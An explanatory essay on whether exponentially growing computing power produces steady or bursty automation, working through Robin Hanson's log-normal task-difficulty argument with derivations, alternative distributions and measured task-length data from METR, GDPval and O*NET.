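# Does automation arrive steadily or in bursts? Task difficulty and exponential computing power

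## What is the argument that exponential computing gives only steady automation?

Much of the automation since the middle of the twentieth century has depended on computers. Computing power has grown by a large percentage almost every year, but the share of work that machines do seems to have risen much more slowly. Predicting automation depends on how these two trends are related. If automation closely follows computing power, a small effect today could come just before an enormous one. If the link is looser, machines may go on displacing people for decades at roughly the present pace.

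Robin Hanson's *Lognormal Jobs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that exponential gains in computer technology can quite plausibly produce only a linear social impact, if jobs differ in the right way in how much computing power they require. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years in AI research. He is responding to a belief he often meets, that because computer technology improves exponentially, its social impact must be exponential too. People who hold this belief take the first substantial effect as a sign that "a tsunami is about to hit".

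### Tasks, compute and the log-normal distribution

A task is one piece of work with a definable result, such as transcribing a recording or checking an invoice. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one worker to do. Hanson writes about jobs, but his reasoning fits tasks better, because machines often take over only part of a job. The US think tank EIG, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the automated tasks. When some tasks disappear, the remaining ones may grow and new ones may appear.

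Compute means computing power, counted in arithmetic operations. A task's difficulty threshold is the amount of compute at which a machine can replace a human on that task. The automated share is the fraction of tasks in a fixed, original set whose thresholds computers have passed. The set has to stay fixed because people keep inventing new work, and a changing set would mix the progress of machines with changes in what people want done.

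A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Something that doubles every two years is about 32 times larger after ten years, 1,000 times larger after twenty and 33,000 times larger after thirty. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 10 is 1 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The logarithms of the three growth figures are about 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so they rise by the same amount each decade. Hanson's argument rests on the fact that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

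The normal distribution is the bell curve, with most cases near the middle and few at either end. A quantity has a log-normal distribution when its logarithm follows that curve. Normal distributions tend to arise when many independent influences add up, and log-normal distributions when they multiply. For example, Allen Downey, who writes about statistics, converted the times of 1,592 finishers in a 10-kilometre race into speeds and found that the speeds looked more log-normal than normal. In kilometres per hour, the fastest runners are further above the typical runner than the slowest are below.

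Hanson's argument depends more on the width of the bell than on its exact shape. This width is the spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task difficulty. Finishers in a road race have a small spread because their speeds differ only by a factor of a few. A reader commented on Overcoming Bias that a log-normal distribution with little variation is nearly identical to a normal one, as with women's heights, and that Hanson's conclusion needs more variation than that. The argument works over many decades only if the hardest tasks require millions or billions of times as much compute as the easiest, or more.

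### The argument step by step

Hanson's reasoning has four premises:

1. Each kind of job has a difficulty threshold, a level of compute that computers need in order to replace humans on it.
2. Across jobs, these thresholds follow a log-normal distribution with a wide spread.
3. Available compute grows by a constant percentage a year.
4. A job goes to machines when available compute passes its threshold.

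From these he concludes that computers displace people from jobs at a roughly linear rate over the long run.

Jobs can be placed on a logarithmic scale by the compute needed to automate them. Exponentially growing compute moves along this scale at constant speed, so the number of jobs it reaches each year depends only on the density of jobs at that point. If the bell curve of jobs is wide, this density changes little from one power of ten to the next, and a similar number of jobs is displaced each year. The approximation works best around the middle of the curve and fails at the ends, where there are fewer jobs.

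A rough calculation shows how much the pace of automation depends on the spread of the thresholds. Suppose compute grows tenfold every seven years, slightly slower than doubling every two. If nearly all thresholds lie within a range of twenty powers of ten, compute takes 140 years to cross them, and on average about 0.7% of the original jobs are automated each year. If the thresholds for the same jobs lie within two powers of ten, the crossing takes 14 years with the same growth in compute, and the average is about 7% a year.

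Hanson claims that the rate is steady when averaged over a long period, not from year to year. In the original post, he allows that jobs may clump along the scale, "giving rise to bursts and lulls" in displacement. This makes the argument more realistic and harder to refute, since a burst in one industry is compatible with it. Only a burst that is large compared with the whole stock of jobs would count against it. Such a burst might come from a cluster of jobs that all need about as much computing power as a human brain.

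His only support for the log-normal shape itself is a note, added later the same night, that many things follow this distribution. Compute may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that self-driving vehicles were waiting for people to understand the problem, not for faster computers. The same reader recalled an old article on simulations of fluid flow, in which better algorithms had reduced the computing needed even faster than hardware had improved. This weakens the argument only a little, because algorithms that improve at a constant percentage a year simply add to the growth rate of effective computing power. An insight that suddenly reduced the computing needed for many tasks at once would be a stronger objection, because it would change the distribution of task difficulty itself.

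### How Hanson has restated it

Hanson has made the same case in several forms, with slightly different assumed distributions. In another post, "This Time Isn't Different", which Afflictor quotes in *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, he replaces computing power with a broader measure of how good machines must be to displace humans. He supposes that this measure is "distributed somewhat evenly over many orders of magnitude". Such a distribution is log-uniform, meaning that every tenfold range between two limits contains equally many tasks. It gives a constant rate of automation until compute reaches the upper limit, whereas a log-normal distribution gives a rate that first rises and then falls. If the range is wide enough, the practical difference over a few decades is small.

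Hanson (2015) made a version of this argument in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, his April 2015 review of *Rise of the Robots* by the software engineer Martin Ford for the magazine *Reason*. Ford had warned that falling hardware prices could let computers displace many jobs quickly if many jobs needed about the same computing power. Hanson accepted the logic but replied that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had held "pretty steady", and that nothing in particular pointed to a big clump of displaceable jobs just ahead. He also reported that experienced AI researchers typically told him their subfield had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Hanson conceded that this small, informal survey might be misleading.

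*This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, again on Overcoming Bias, makes a similar forecast without the log-normal argument. Hanson compares the machine learning of the time to an improvement that works only on the very largest pipes. Such an improvement makes for vivid demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes lies in small ones. He argues that most firms would gain more from simple statistics on well-prepared data. If self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, he writes, that would still fall within the historical range of job automation. For a burst to be clearly outside that range, another ten jobs of that size would have to disappear in the same period.

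That yardstick fits Hanson's wider view of innovation. In 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that most innovation consists of many little things, with a few bigger ones once in a while, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He returned to the log-normal argument in a long interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, which Metacast's *Is AGI Far?* (2024) dates to February 2024. Metacast lists a segment called "Standard deviation in automation", followed directly by "Computing power grows exponentially but automation grows steadily".

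Hanson expects automation to stay steady only until a later speedup. In an October 2011 comment on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that he expected "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century, though not soon. He gave a similar forecast in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, where he put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, at around 2150 and expected economic growth to become "astronomical" once it arrived.

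His more recent statements lean further towards delay. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he says he has come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the book's world of computer-emulated minds will arrive later than he had hoped. He attributes the delay to a decline in population and, with it, innovation. His doubt about whether technology will keep improving bears on the premise of constant growth in compute, but not on the idea that tasks differ enormously in difficulty.

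The AI researcher Ege Erdil reads the same slow trend differently. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he said that AI had automated only a very small fraction of the economy, and that extrapolating this fraction, as Hanson likes to do, would put full automation centuries away. Erdil rejected that conclusion, but he was equally unwilling to extrapolate recent leaps in AI ability to full automation by 2027 or 2030. He held that no existing trend line could be used to predict the date.

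### Using the past as evidence

In the Ford review, Hanson infers the wide spread of difficulty from past trends, without measuring the computing needs of a sample of jobs. Computing became vastly cheaper while displacement held steady, so he concludes that jobs must "vary greatly" in the computing power they require and lie fairly evenly along that scale. This is a reasonable inference to the best explanation, but the same steady past cannot also count as independent confirmation that the spread is wide. That confirmation has to come from direct data on the difficulty of tasks or from displacement in later years that the theory predicted in advance.

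Other explanations also fit the same history. Firms may take decades to adopt what computers can already do, so displacement could look slow and steady even if the thresholds lay close together. In his post on the AI boom, Hanson himself lists obstacles to using prediction software that have little to do with computing power: data in an unsuitable form, the need for large reorganisations, departments that do not want to lose control of their data, and staff without the right skills.

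Even a perfect record of the past would cover only the thresholds that compute has already passed, so any claim about higher thresholds is an extrapolation. The record Hanson relied on was also far from perfect. In the same review in which he called the displacement rate pretty steady, he wrote that he would like to see a time series of the rates at which automation had displaced jobs, and wondered whether it might be too hard to say which past jobs had gone to machines. The argument's main premise, that displacement has been steady, was therefore an informed impression rather than a measurement.

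### Steady in what sense?

"Steady automation" can refer to what machines are able to do, to what people use them for, or to the effect on output and jobs. The difficulty threshold marks the point at which a machine *can* replace a human, so it describes only capability. Hanson's fourth premise moves directly from capability to use, as if employers replaced workers as soon as they could. In practice, cost, law, habit and the obstacles just mentioned slow adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference published by AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan likewise treats invention and innovation as separate stages that precede economic impact.

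There is also a gap between the use of automation and its effect on employment. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected to bank tellers as an example of displacement because the number of teller jobs had not fallen as cash machines spread. The reply conceded that a different example was needed. Machines had taken over a central task of tellers without eliminating the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, suggests that current AI may similarly take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. A few months earlier, Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, had written that he and his colleagues saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. This evidence about employment does not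 show how fast the abilities of AI systems are growing.

Hanson tests his view with bets about the economy as a whole. In the Ford review he reports betting $1,200, at 12 to 1, that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025, and $1,000, at 20 to 1, that computer and electronics hardware would not exceed 5% of US output by the same year. Winning such bets would show that no economic upheaval had occurred, but machines could still have gained abilities unevenly, since a burst of new capability could take years to appear in the national accounts.

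Steady automation can also have abrupt effects. One reader of Overcoming Bias called the phrase "linear social impact" fuzzy for this reason. The reader argued that even if machines displace the same number of people every year, political change could come quickly once the displaced made up a large enough part of the population, unless most of them found new jobs.

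## How does exponential growth become a steady rate, and when does it not?

Hanson's four premises imply a short formula for the pace of automation. The formula supports a steady pace in the middle of a wide distribution of task difficulty, though that pace could be very fast. It also shows that one disagreement about the argument comes from using "linear" to mean two different things.

### The derivation

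Let C₀ be the compute available at the start and g its growth rate, the yearly increase in its natural logarithm. Natural logarithms, written ln, use the number e (about 2.718) as their base, so one power of ten is about 2.3 on this scale. After t years, compute and its logarithm are:

C(t) = C₀ · exp(gt)

ln C(t) = ln C₀ + gt

The second line rises by the same amount, g, every year.

Now suppose that the natural logarithm of the difficulty threshold follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the spread. The mean marks the median task, with half of all tasks easier and half harder. Machines can do every task whose threshold lies below C(t), so the automated share is the part of the bell curve to the left of ln C(t). It helps to measure the distance between compute and the median task in units of the spread:

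z = (ln C₀ + gt − μ) / σ

At z = −1, compute is still one spread short of the median task. At z = 0 it has reached that task, and at z = 1 it is one spread beyond. The automated share is then:

automated share = Φ(z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. It equals 2% at z = −2, 16% at z = −1, 50% at z = 0, 84% at z = 1 and 98% at z = 2.

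The yearly gain is the slope of this share over time. Each year z rises by g/σ, and for each unit of z the share rises by the height of the bell curve at that point, φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). Multiplying the two gives:

yearly gain = (g/σ) · φ(z)

The first factor depends on how fast compute grows relative to the spread of the tasks. The second depends only on how far compute has moved through the distribution. This second factor is 0.40 at z = 0, 0.24 one spread to either side, and 0.05 two spreads to either side.

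The automated share follows an S-curve over time. It starts almost flat, steepens until the median (z = 0) and then flattens again, so it is nearly straight only in the middle. Within half a spread of the median, a range that contains 38% of all tasks, the yearly gain stays within 12% of its peak. The gain is 61% of its peak one spread from the median and 14% two spreads away.

Other bell-shaped distributions give much the same path. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), an analysis of AI automation based on thousands of workers' evaluations, models the odds that an AI system succeeds at a task of a given length, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If these odds grow by the same factor with each equal step in release date, the chance of success, p, follows an S-curve called the logistic and rises at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). This rate is highest when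 p is 50%, and about a third as high when p is 10% or 90%. The model describes success rates rather than the share of tasks that machines can do, but in both cases a constant speed on one scale becomes an S-curve on another.

### A worked example

For sixty years, the performance of the best computer chips has doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law (Korinek and Suh, 2024, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*). This is a continuous growth rate of g = 0.347 per year. If the spread of task difficulty is σ = 7, or about three powers of ten, a task one spread above the median needs about a million times as much compute as a task one spread below it.

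With these values z rises by about 0.05 a year, so compute takes twenty years to cross one spread. The automated share of the original tasks grows by 0.3 percentage points a year at z = −2, 1.2 points at z = −1, 2.0 points at z = 0 and 1.2 points at z = 1. Starting from z = −2, successive decades add about 4, 9, 15, 19, 19, 15, 9 and 4 points. The pace is nearly steady across the middle two decades, but the fourth decade brings more than four times as much automation as the first.

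If the tasks have a spread of 0.7 and everything else stays the same, the yearly gain peaks at about 20 percentage points, and machines take over the middle 68% of tasks in four years instead of forty.

Faster growth in compute has the same effect as a smaller spread. If σ is 7 but compute grows 4.5-fold a year, g is 1.5. The gain then peaks at about 8.6 points a year, and the middle 68% of tasks takes a little over nine years. Korinek and Suh note that the compute used in cutting-edge AI systems grew nearly this fast over the decade before they wrote, doubling roughly every six months (fourfold a year). Part of the disagreement about the speed of automation is therefore about which kind of compute matters. If machines replace people when a given amount of computing becomes cheap enough, the speed depends on the price of chips. If they do so when developers can assemble enough compute to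 train a capable system, it also depends on spending, which can for a time grow much faster than chips improve.

The formula also applies when the growth rate changes, because the gain at any moment depends on the growth rate at that moment. A switch from doubling every two years to doubling every six months would immediately quadruple the yearly gain, even if the tasks were spread smoothly. If chips doubled in performance every two years and better algorithms also halved the compute needed for each task over the same period, the gain would be twice what chips alone would produce.

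The ratio g/σ therefore determines the speed of automation, and a steady rate can still be fast. To forecast slow automation, one must also assume that the spread σ is very large compared with the growth rate g. If compute doubles every two years, σ would have to be about 14, or six powers of ten, to keep the yearly gain below one percentage point even at its peak. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, σ would have to be about 60, or 26 powers of ten.

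### Two meanings of "linear"

The "linear rate" of displacement in Hanson's conclusion can mean either that the total number of displaced jobs rises in a straight line or that the number displaced each year does, in which case the total grows faster and faster.

A reader of Overcoming Bias took it in the second sense and pointed out that if yearly displacement grows linearly, the cumulative number of displaced jobs grows with the square of time. The respondent agreed that this holds for the fraction of the original jobs, but added that displaced workers move to the jobs that remain, so the percentage of workers displaced each year "should stay pretty constant in the middle of the distribution".

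The word "quadratic" fits one stretch of the curve. The flank of the bell curve is straightest at z = −1, so around that point the yearly gain rises by nearly the same amount each year and the total grows roughly with the square of time. By z = 0 the gain has stopped rising and the total follows a straight line, after which it grows more and more slowly. Another reader's caveat that the argument works only on the left-hand side of the distribution is right about rising displacement, but a roughly constant gain occurs on both sides of the median.

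The claim about the percentage of workers is harder to defend. As a percentage of the original tasks, the yearly gain in the worked example goes from 1.2 to 2.0 and back to 1.2, which might pass for fairly constant. But the reply assumes that workers move to the remaining tasks, and this changes the base of the percentage. If they spread themselves evenly over the tasks that humans still do, the percentage displaced in a year equals the removal rate, which is the tasks automated in a year as a fraction of those still done by humans at its start:

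removal rate ≈ (g/σ) · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

In the worked example, machines take over about 1.4% of the remaining human tasks a year at z = −1, 4% at z = 0 and 7.5% at z = 1. The rate rises more than fivefold between z = −1 and z = 1 because machines take over the same 1.2% of the original tasks a year at both points, while the share humans still do falls from 84% to 16%. For workers, this means that machines take over about 18% of the remaining human tasks in the ten years after z = −1, and about 57% in the ten years after z = 1.

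This rise does not depend on the numbers in the example. In *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004) study the failure rate of machines, which is the chance that a machine that has survived to a certain age breaks down at that age. The removal rate has the same form, with tasks that humans still do in place of machines that still run. Bagnoli and Bergstrom prove that the failure rate always rises if the density (the height of the distribution) is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward-opening parabola. The removal rate therefore rises from beginning to end when difficulty is log-normal and compute grows exponentially at a constant rate.

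The result for the normal distribution applies here because compute moves in equal steps along the logarithm of difficulty, where the distribution is normal. Bagnoli and Bergstrom also note that the log-normal density is not log-concave, and its failure rate rises and then falls. The log-normal result would apply if compute moved in equal steps along difficulty itself.

The reply could still hold if people keep inventing tasks that machines cannot yet do. The pool of human tasks then need not shrink, and the percentage of workers displaced each year could stay level. But the log-normal distribution does not imply that people will keep inventing such tasks, so this is an additional assumption.

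The choice of base also matters for reading historical data. The number of jobs lost to machines each year per hundred workers is closer to a removal rate than to a gain in the automated share. In the middle of a log-normal distribution, this number should climb steeply unless new tasks offset the rise, so a long period in which it stayed constant would not be evidence that automation was in that middle range.

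### Could a straight line be the bottom of an S-curve?

In October 2011 the economist Arnold Kling objected on Econlib that a long S-curve can look like a straight line for quite a while near the bottom, "but then the curvature starts to matter". He was commenting on a discussion in which Hanson had described automation as slow and methodical, with no sudden threshold nearby. The formula supports Kling's objection. In the worked example, the yearly gain more than doubles in the decade after z = −2, from less than 0.3 percentage points to more than 0.6. Yet a straight line joining the start and end of that decade stays within half a percentage point of the curve, so only very good data could show the bend.

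A reader of the same post applied the bell curve to people instead of tasks. The reader assumed that the intelligence quotient (IQ) of machines rises linearly and that machines replace workers at or below their own level, and expected a tipping point when machines reached IQs in the 70s, 80s and 90s. The mathematics is the same as Hanson's. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 70 is at z = −2, and machines would replace more than seven times as many workers per year at 100 as at 70. Hanson and this reader could therefore agree on the shape of the curve but make opposite forecasts, because they place the present at different points on it or expect compute to move along it at different speeds.

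Early data may be a poor guide to the rest of such a curve. *Distribution Models for Diffusion of Advanced Technologies by Company Size* (Tani, 1988) used a similar derivation to forecast the spread of advanced industrial robots in Japanese manufacturing. In this model, a company buys robots once they cost less than the labour they save over three and a half years. Robots pay off first at large companies, where wages are higher and the cost per robot is lower. Robot prices fall by a constant percentage a year while wages rise, so the minimum company size at which a robot is worthwhile also falls by a constant percentage, about half each year with Tani's estimates. Company size has the same role in this model as task difficulty has in Hanson's argument.

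Tani's modelled adoption follows a steep S-curve, rising from about 4% in 1980 to 32% in 1985 and reaching its ceiling in 1992, although the price of a robot relative to wages falls by only about 13% a year. Adoption is this fast because companies do not differ enough in size to spread it over a longer period. Tani put the ceiling at 193,000 robots, whereas a simple logistic curve Tani had fitted earlier levelled off at 142,000. Tani concluded that a ceiling estimated by fitting a simple growth curve may be unreliable even when the fit looks good. The date of the ceiling is also uncertain, because adoption would reach it about ten years later if robot prices gradually stopped falling between 1985 and 1990.

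Hanson's argument has a partial defence against Kling. The yearly gain grows at the rate −z · g/σ, so in the worked example it grows by about 10% a year at z = −2, 5% at z = −1 and not at all at z = 0. A long enough record should reveal this growth, which is more useful for predicting the future than the size of the gain.

Suppose that compute doubles every two years and machines now gain 1.2 points a year. A spread of 7 at z = −1 would produce this gain, which would then peak at 2.0 points a year in twenty years. A spread of 2 at z = −1.9 would also produce it, but the gain would peak at almost 7 points a year in eleven years. Past gains would distinguish the two cases, because five years ago the yearly gain would have been 0.9 points with the wide spread and 0.2 with the narrow one.

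Several decades of nearly constant gains would therefore rule out a single narrow bell curve whose steep part was about to begin. Kling's objection is strong when the record is short or as imprecise as Hanson's. Even a long, precise record could not rule out a separate group of tasks of similar difficulty further up the scale.

### Other distributions of difficulty

For any distribution of task difficulty, not only the log-normal, the yearly gain equals g times the density of tasks at the current level of ln C(t). If compute grows at a constant rate, a graph of yearly automation over time therefore has the same shape as the distribution of log-difficulty. A plateau in the distribution produces a period of constant gains, and a peak produces a burst.

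The table compares the log-normal distribution with three alternatives, assuming compute doubles every two years. The first three rows have the same spread, σ = 7. In the last row, 80% of tasks have that spread, and the other 20% form a narrow group with a spread of 0.7, centred about a thousand times higher than the wide group's median.

| Distribution of task difficulty | Yearly gain in the automated share | Removal rate | How it ends |
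|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | Rises from 0.3 points at z = −2 to 2.0 at z = 0, then falls | Rises throughout, from 0.3% at z = −2 to almost 12% at z = 2 | Fades out slowly |
| Log-uniform | 1.4 points every year for 70 years | Rises from 1.4% to 100% | Stops suddenly, with every task automated |
| Pareto | 5 points at first, halving every 14 years | About 5% throughout | Never quite ends |
| Wide and narrow groups | 1.6 points at the median of the wide group, 4.9 at the burst twenty years later, 0.5 ten years after that | 2.6%, then about 22%, then about 10% | Fades out slowly after the burst |

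Only the log-uniform distribution, which spreads tasks evenly along the logarithmic scale as Hanson did in "This Time Isn't Different", gives an exactly constant yearly gain. Because tasks disappear at an even pace, the fraction of remaining tasks lost each year is one divided by the number of years left, so human work ends abruptly. Ten years before the end, humans still do 14% of the original tasks and lose a tenth of those in the following year. The earlier course of the automated share doesn't show that the end is close.

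The research institute Epoch AI uses nearly this distribution in *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI. The automated share stays at its initial level until compute reaches a lower limit, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100% at an upper limit. The "FLOP gap" is the distance between these limits in powers of ten (a FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step). If the gap is five powers of ten and the initial share is 10%, for example, each tenfold increase in compute between the limits automates another 18% of tasks. That is 2.7 percentage points a year if compute doubles every two years, and almost 12 if it grows 4.5-fold a year.

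Epoch AI chose the straight line because it is easy to work with, and any other function can replace it in the model, so the choice is not evidence that real tasks are spread evenly along the scale. Compute in *GATE* also includes the effect of better software, and how fast it grows depends on how much the simulated economy invests. Automation can therefore speed up or slow down over time even where the automated share is a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

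In a Pareto distribution, each doubling of difficulty leaves the same fraction of the remaining tasks above it. With a spread of 7, that fraction is about 91%. Compute that doubles at regular intervals therefore removes a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each time, and the removal rate is k · g, where k measures how quickly the tail thins out. Korinek and Suh use this case as their business-as-usual scenario. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) fits a Pareto tail with k = 1.31 to the lengths of tasks that take humans more than four hours, though length is not compute. Under a Pareto distribution, the reply on Overcoming Bias is exactly right, since the percentage of workers displaced each year never changes. But the automated share grows by less each year, with its largest gain at the beginning.

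The logistic curve in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* suggests a case between the log-normal and the Pareto. If the automated share, and not just the success rate on a given task, followed a logistic curve, the removal rate would rise at first, as with a log-normal distribution, and then level off, as with a Pareto. The logistic and normal curves look almost the same in the middle and differ mainly in the upper tail, among the hardest tasks. Compute reaches those tasks last, so records of automation so far are of little help in telling the two curves apart.

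The mixture of a wide and a narrow group also comes from the comments on Overcoming Bias. One reader argued that many jobs need a similar amount of computing power, close to that of a human brain. The respondent granted that the distribution might combine a wide group of jobs that need much less than a whole brain with a narrow group that need most of one. Displacement would then be steady while technology was "many sigmas below the mean of the narrow part", but might grow suddenly as technology approached that mean. The respondent guessed that most jobs belonged to the wide group.

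The sigmas in this reply are the narrow group's, so "many" of them can pass quickly. In the table's example, three of them equal an eightfold increase in compute, or six years of doubling every two years. Six years before the middle of the burst, the yearly gain is about 1.3 points, of which the narrow group contributes less than a twentieth of a point. Four years before, the gain is 1.7 points, which could easily look like an ordinary fluctuation. At the middle of the burst it is 4.9 points, and four years later it is back to 1.3. The trend over the forty years before the burst would have looked much the same without the narrow group.

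## How is task difficulty actually distributed?

No one has measured how much compute each task in the economy needs. There is a theoretical reason to expect a log-normal distribution, but it doesn't determine how wide the distribution is. Data on how long people take to do tasks, used as a proxy for compute, fit a log-normal fairly well in the middle. However, the spread in these data is much smaller than slow automation requires, and the upper tail is uncertain.

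### Why difficulty might be log-normal

Suppose the compute a task needs is the product of several independent factors, such as the amount of material to read, the number of options to compare at each step, the precision of the result and the number of attempts. The logarithm of the compute is then the sum of the logarithms of these factors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is approximately normally distributed as long as no single one dominates, so difficulty would be approximately log-normal.

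For example, if ten factors each either double or halve the compute a task needs, with equal probability, one task in 1,024 needs 1,024 times as much compute as the median task. Another one in 1,024 needs 1/1,024 as much, and the rest fall in between, forming a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The spread is 0.69 × √10, or about 2.2. Each factor would have to multiply or divide the compute by about nine to produce the spread of 7 in the earlier example.

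Hanson is right that many things follow a log-normal distribution. The concentrations of elements in rock, the incubation periods of infectious diseases and the abundance of species in an ecosystem often do. But most of these examples have a spread between about 0.3 and 1.1. The spread reaches 3.5 for the abundance of bird species and just over 5 for the energy of hail clouds, which is an extreme case. Familiar examples therefore support the shape Hanson assumed, but not a spread of 7 or more.

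The multiplicative reasoning can also fail. If one factor outweighs the others, the distribution of difficulty resembles the distribution of that factor. If many tasks share a demanding requirement, such as human-level vision, their difficulties cluster. A long project may be a series of steps whose compute adds up instead of multiplying. Pooling several kinds of work with different typical difficulties can give a distribution with several peaks or a heavier tail. If the number of factors varies from task to task, the product can have a Pareto tail. *Lognormals and friends* (2020), a set of lecture slides from the University of Vermont, covers a related case, "random growth with variable lifespan".

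Even when the reasoning holds, a sum of independent quantities approaches the normal curve more slowly in the tails than in the middle. The theory is therefore least reliable for the hardest tasks.

### Human time as a substitute for compute

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is the main source of measured task lengths. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on METR's software and research tasks and compared those times with the success rates of AI systems.

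The time a task takes humans is a good but uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of 228 METR tasks for AI from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold.

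This matters for Hanson's argument because a smooth distribution of human times can hide a cluster of tasks that are equally difficult for machines. About a quarter of the METR tasks with measured times take people between 6 and 24 minutes, well inside the flat stretch. Steadily improving AI would tend to become able to do these tasks at around the same time.

Individual tasks can also depart far from the pattern. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. These exceptions make the true distribution of difficulty wider than human times suggest.

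### Where the data come from

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, compares three collections of task lengths. The first consists of 96 METR tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. To time the tasks, METR recruited people with a degree from a leading university or more than three years of relevant experience, and paid them extra for succeeding and for being fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Leaving out failed attempts and rewarding speed both make the recorded times shorter than a typical worker would need.

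METR chose these tasks to test AI, so they are not a random sample of anyone's work. They have automatic scoring, clear goals and little outside context. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes the current set of 228 tasks, acknowledges that METR updated the set "without having a rigid selection criteria". Only 31 of the 228 tasks are thought to take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 have only estimated lengths, so Tadepalli leaves them out.

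The second collection comes from a METR study of 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers supplied 246 real issues (bugs to fix or features to add) from software projects they already worked on, and reported how long each one took. The researchers asked for issues that would take at most two hours and told developers to split longer ones. Some of the times are for issues on which developers were allowed to use AI.

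The third is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work and reported how long each one takes in practice. Other professionals in the same occupation checked these times. The tasks cover 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. They leave out physical work, work that depends on communication between people and work that needs extensive unwritten knowledge.

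*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the analysis of workers' evaluations mentioned earlier, covers a broader range of tasks. They come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation does. A language model narrowed 18,786 O*NET tasks to 11,768 on which AI might cut the time needed by at least 10%. Another model then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and people with experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take. The published results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

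All four collections depend on what people count as one task. A three-month project can be one task or fifty, and the developers in the METR study had instructions to split long issues. Some of the measured spread therefore reflects how people divide up work rather than how difficult it is.

### How wide is the spread?

In a normal distribution, a quarter of cases lie more than 0.67 standard deviations below the median and a quarter lie more than 0.67 above it. The spread of a log-normal can therefore be estimated from its quartiles:

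σ ≈ ln(upper quartile / lower quartile) / 1.35

The table applies this to the three collections and to the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI has made public. The "expected longest task" is the median length of the longest task in a log-normal sample of the same size.

| Collection | Tasks | Quartiles, in hours | Spread σ | Expected longest task | Actual longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR timed tasks | 96 | 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 | 1.9 | 42 hours | 18.5 hours |
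| Software issues | 246 | 0.7, 1.2, 2.2 | 0.8 | 13 hours | 10 hours |
| GDPval, all tasks | 1,320 | 2, 4, 8 | 1.0 | 116 hours | 605 hours |
| GDPval, public tasks | 220 | 2.4, 5, 10 | 1.1 | 91 hours | 100 hours |

The middle of each distribution looks log-normal, because the ratio of the upper quartile to the median is about the same as the ratio of the median to the lower quartile. GDPval's quartiles of 2, 4 and 8 hours may look neater than they really are, since people tend to report round numbers.

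The O*NET examples fit a log-normal distribution even better. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* reports a median length of 2.75 hours, with a tenth of examples taking half an hour or less and a tenth taking 25 hours or more. These figures imply a spread of 1.5. The shortest 1% take about 6 minutes or less and the longest 1% take about 5 days or more, which implies the same spread if a day means 24 hours. Average length varies from 1.3 hours in healthcare support to 21.3 hours in architecture and engineering, yet the combined distribution is close to log-normal between 6 minutes and 5 days.

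If the compute needed for a task rises in proportion to the time it takes a human, these spreads are far too small for automation to be slow. With compute doubling every two years and a spread between 1.0 and 1.9, the share of tasks automated grows by 7 to 14 percentage points a year at its fastest, compared with 2 points for a spread of 7.

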